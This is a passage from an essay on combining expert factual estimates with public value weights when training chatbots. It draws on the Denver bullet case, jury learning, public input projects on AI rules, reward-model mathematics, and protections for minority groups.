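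Any procedure for making public decisions needs rules about who votes and what counts as a fair discussion, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. The principles that everyone can accept may also be too vague to guide a chatbot. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts can avoid illegitimate coercion in other ways, such as ensuring that people can choose between AI systems with different values.

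They conclude that relying on only experts or only the public may not be enough, and describe several ways to combine the two. Experts could decide some kinds of case and the public others. The two groups could also divide the steps within a case: identifying the relevant considerations, deciding how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Or they could share a step. For instance, the public could propose considerations and experts could add any that were missing.

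### The Denver police bullets

A dispute in Denver shows how dividing the steps can work. In 1974 the city's police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point bullets. The police chief said the new bullets flattened on impact, so they would be better at stopping someone from shooting back and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the bullets were a type of outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

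The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who reported the case in 1976, thought that everyone was doing someone else's job. Officials were arguing about ballistics, and ballistics experts were arguing about policy. Hammond and Adelman separated the two:

1. They found out from the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. There were three considerations: how well it stopped an attacker, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders.
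2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each of the three.
3. The weights came from the policy side. In the final calculation, each consideration counted for one third.
4. A formula, the same kind of weighted sum as a rubric score, combined the weights with the experts' ratings.

The calculation identified a bullet that stopped attackers better than the department's existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the department began using it.

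Some invented ratings show what the formula does. Each runs from 0 to 100, and higher is always better:

| | Stops an attacker | Avoids serious injury | Spares bystanders | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bullet | 30 | 45 | 40 | 38 |
| Hollow-point bullet | 85 | 15 | 65 | 55 |
| Third bullet | 65 | 55 | 70 | 63 |

The third bullet beats the existing one on every count, so it wins that comparison whatever the weights. The weights matter when we compare it with the hollow-point bullet. If stopping an attacker has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the hollow-point bullet wins when:

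85w + 40(1 − w) > 65w + 62.5(1 − w)

This is true when w is more than about 0.53, so someone who thinks stopping an attacker matters more than the other two considerations together could still prefer the hollow-point bullet.

The real bullet also beat the existing one on all three counts, which makes Denver an easier case than many. Much of the dispute disappeared once someone looked for a bullet that both sides should prefer to the old one. Developers could likewise look for a third answer before asking anyone to choose between two bad ones. But Denver is weaker evidence that people will accept a formula when one side has to lose something.

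### Using the same steps for a chatbot

For the feverish child, the doctors' job would be to predict what happens to 1,000 children whose parents send the same message. Suppose they estimate that 60 of the children have an emergency. If the chatbot sends everyone to hospital, there will be 940 needless trips and no missed emergencies. If it tells parents to stay at home and watch for warning signs, there will be 100 needless trips and 10 missed emergencies.

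The doctors don't say which answer is better. As before, let C be the cost of a needless trip and L the loss from a missed emergency. Sending everyone is better when:

940C < 100C + 10L

which means that L is more than 84C. Parents who think a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip should prefer the advice to stay at home, and those who think it is 100 times as bad should prefer to send everyone. The developer can check the doctors' estimates against hospital records, and use the parents' ratio for thousands of other answers about fevers.

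Few parents could state such a ratio if asked. Research since the 1950s has found that people often can't say accurately how much weight they give to different considerations. The usual alternative is to have each person judge many imaginary cases, then calculate the weights that best reproduce their judgments. Later experiments found that people were quite good at recognising their own weights in a list that included other people's. A developer could therefore infer a parent's ratio from a series of choices, tell her what it implies, and let her change it.

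Using a formula may also remove some disagreement, because it weighs information the same way every time. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied pairs of people who had learned to weigh the same information differently and then had to reach joint decisions. Their weights became more similar over time, but they kept disagreeing, more because each person applied the new weights inconsistently than because the weights still differed.

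### Choosing a jury

Another approach keeps people's verdicts whole and lets the designer decide whose verdicts count. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as "jury learning", and tested it on the problem of deciding which online comments are toxic. It works roughly as follows:

1. Many people label comments, and the researchers record who gave each label.
2. A model learns to predict how each of these people would label a new comment.
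3. The designer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, or a jury with several members of the group that a comment insults.
4. The system fills the seats with suitable people from the data, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up, so that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals.

Coyne treats jury learning as an example of authority because it involves choosing who should decide instead of finding out who is most accurate. In a trial with content moderators, the juries they chose changed 14% of the decisions. An ordinary model trained on everyone's labels also gives some people more weight than others, but nobody has to choose who they are.

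For medical answers, a jury of six doctors and six parents would be a poor substitute for the Denver method, because each juror's vote would still mix facts and values. A parent who overestimates the danger of fevers would vote on that mistake, and a doctor would vote on her own view of how much risk is acceptable. It would be better to choose jurors for their values and give every juror the doctors' estimates before the vote.

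The jurors' authority is also doubtful. They labelled some comments once, and a model now predicts how they would label others. They haven't discussed the new case or agreed to decide it, and they can't object if the prediction is wrong. The predictions may be good evidence of what people like the jurors think, but the designer can't share responsibility for the decision with them.

### Asking the public about rules

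Developers can also ask the public to set general rules and let a model apply them. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their views with its own rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI reported that they mostly agreed with the rules, and it made some changes where they didn't.

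OpenAI chose which changes to make, so in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence about what people want and didn't exercise authority. To give them authority, the company would have had to commit in advance to accepting their verdict on at least some questions.

General rules also leave much undecided. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some a model that would share unpopular views. Others disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety rules should be.

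These low percentages mainly show which values came to mind first, because the answers averaged 40 words in a survey of about 20 questions that typically took 13 minutes. Someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it a great deal, so the percentages don't mean that most people reject the other values. A list of values also doesn't include weights, so knowing that the public wants a chatbot to be both cautious and respectful doesn't settle what it should tell the man with heart failure.

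Public input is more useful if the questions include the trade-off. A developer could describe the 840 extra trips and the 10 missed emergencies and ask people which outcome they would choose, instead of asking whether safety matters. Many respondents also told the researchers what AI should do by default and what it should do only on request, a distinction people can't express by choosing between two answers.

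### Keeping the disagreement

Suppose ten doctors compare two answers, and six prefer A. If the developer records only the majority's preference, the reward model learns that A is better, just as it would if all ten had agreed. If the developer records the 60% share instead, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by only about 0.4 points, the gap that corresponds to a 60% chance that a doctor prefers A.

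Keeping the share in the reward model doesn't keep it in the chatbot, because the next stage of training favours higher scores. In the standard method, a number called β controls how far training can move the chatbot from where it started. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, then in theory it will give answer A afterwards with probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)/β)

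If β is 1, the chatbot gives answer A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, which allows training to change the chatbot more, it gives answer A about 98% of the time, so four of the ten doctors would almost never see the answer they preferred.

Giving each answer as often as doctors choose it would not be much better, because chance shouldn't decide whether a parent who asks about a fever is told to go to hospital or stay at home. Researchers on "pluralistic" AI have described chatbots that instead present the range of reasonable views or adapt to the user's values. The chatbot could tell the parent that doctors differ about such cases because some accept more needless trips than others, and ask how hard it would be to get to a hospital. This answer takes longer to read, so it suits a close decision better than an obvious emergency.

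The developer can also use this split before training to find out why doctors disagree about an answer, by asking each of them to estimate the likely outcomes. If their estimates differ, the developer needs better evidence or a clearer question. If the estimates are similar but the verdicts differ, the choice probably depends on values, and the developer can ask the people affected.

#### Protecting smaller groups

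An average can hide a group that always loses. Suppose 80% of users rate answer A at 9 out of 10 and answer B at 7, while the other 20% rate A at 2 and B at 6:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over all users | Lowest group rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Answer B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

The average favours A, but a rule that protects the worse-off group favours B. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues, proposes training a chatbot on the second kind of rule. In the same year, Ramesh and colleagues proposed a related method that prioritises, during training, groups whose preferences the model has so far learned badly.

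These methods aren't neutral either. The second rule would still choose B if the smaller group were 1% of users and the larger group strongly preferred A. Someone also has to decide which groups to count. If the developer divides users by age, it may miss a disagreement between people with and without disabilities.

### Objections to dividing the work

The division assumes that experts can report facts without settling values. As the discussion of words such as "harmful" showed, this is often only partly possible. Denver's experts rated the chance of "serious" injury, and someone had to decide which injuries were serious. The list of considerations can also be incomplete. If residents worried that more powerful bullets would make them trust the police less, the formula gave that worry no weight. A developer can reduce but not eliminate these problems by letting affected people add considerations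 and define the important words before the experts begin, and by repeating the process when new cases show that something is missing.

Experts may also disagree about the facts in ways that match their politics. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* describes two camps, one favouring stricter gun laws and the other looser ones. They seemed to agree on what gun policy should achieve but assessed the policies very differently. If a developer took its factual estimates from only one camp, applying the public's weights to them would produce that camp's conclusions. The developer should recruit from both camps, publish their estimates separately, and check whether the choice between two answers depends on which camp is right.

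#### Uninformed or unfair weights

A more basic objection is that the public's preferences aren't worth following. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people hold systematic misconceptions and reward answers that agree with those misconceptions. They want every AI system to be competent and to pursue its users' goals only in accurate, honest and lawful ways, whatever raters prefer.

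This is a good reason not to let users vote on whether aspirin is safe for a feverish child, but a much weaker reason to let experts set the weights, which Kazeev and Phan don't propose. They leave many value trade-offs open to people's different views, as long as the answers meet those minimum standards. They also say that whether advice is competent depends on the user's goal.

People who set weights still need to understand what they are choosing. After learning about the evidence, some patients with back pain changed their minds in favour of surgery and others changed their minds against it. Doctors can explain what untreated meningitis does to a child, and parents of children who have had it can describe living with the consequences. The developer should then check that people understood the explanation. It should also compare groups who heard it from different sources, because an expert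 can influence the weights by choosing what to emphasise.

Informed weights can still be unfair. A representative sample of the public would contain few people who use wheelchairs, and the rest might share most doctors' gloomy view of life with a disability. Coyne argues that raters who exercise authority should represent the population, while raters who help identify harms should be diverse, because people often notice only the harms that could happen to them. These two aims may conflict here. He also notes that majority rule is easier to accept when those who lose one vote have a chance of winning the next. A small group that always loses lacks that reason to accept the result.

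People who live with paralysis have a better claim than the general public to decide how much each consideration should count in an answer about life after paralysis. A broader sample of raters makes more sense for an answer that affects everyone, such as how readily to send people to a crowded emergency room, because overcrowding also harms other patients.

#### Who chooses the panel

The developer usually decides which people count as affected, how to select them and which questions they will answer. It could use these choices to regain the control it gave up over the verdict. If another panel made these choices, someone would still have to choose that panel.

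Coyne answers that an organisation can create a body and then leave it alone, as governments do with independent agencies. The developer could have an outside organisation draw the panel by lot, publish the questions and the rule for combining votes before anyone answers, and promise to explain publicly any decision to reject the result. These steps wouldn't give the panel the authority of an elected legislature, but they would let users see whether the developer had kept its promise, which users can't do when it picks the raters and the weights in private.

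#### Cost

Coyne accepts that separate processes for separate questions would need more computing power. They would also need more people, but asking people about values may not be the expensive part. Paying 300 parents $25 each for an hour's work would cost $7,500, the same as 50 hours of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. Recruiting a random sample and preparing balanced information would add to the cost, but the developer could reuse the resulting weights until the facts or people's views changed.

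Not every rating needs to be divided this way. If one answer is better under any plausible weights, a doctor can simply say so. The developer can save the longer process for choices that are common, have serious consequences and depend on the weights. The threshold for sending a feverish child to hospital meets all three conditions, while the choice between two equally accurate ways of explaining how to use a thermometer meets only the first.
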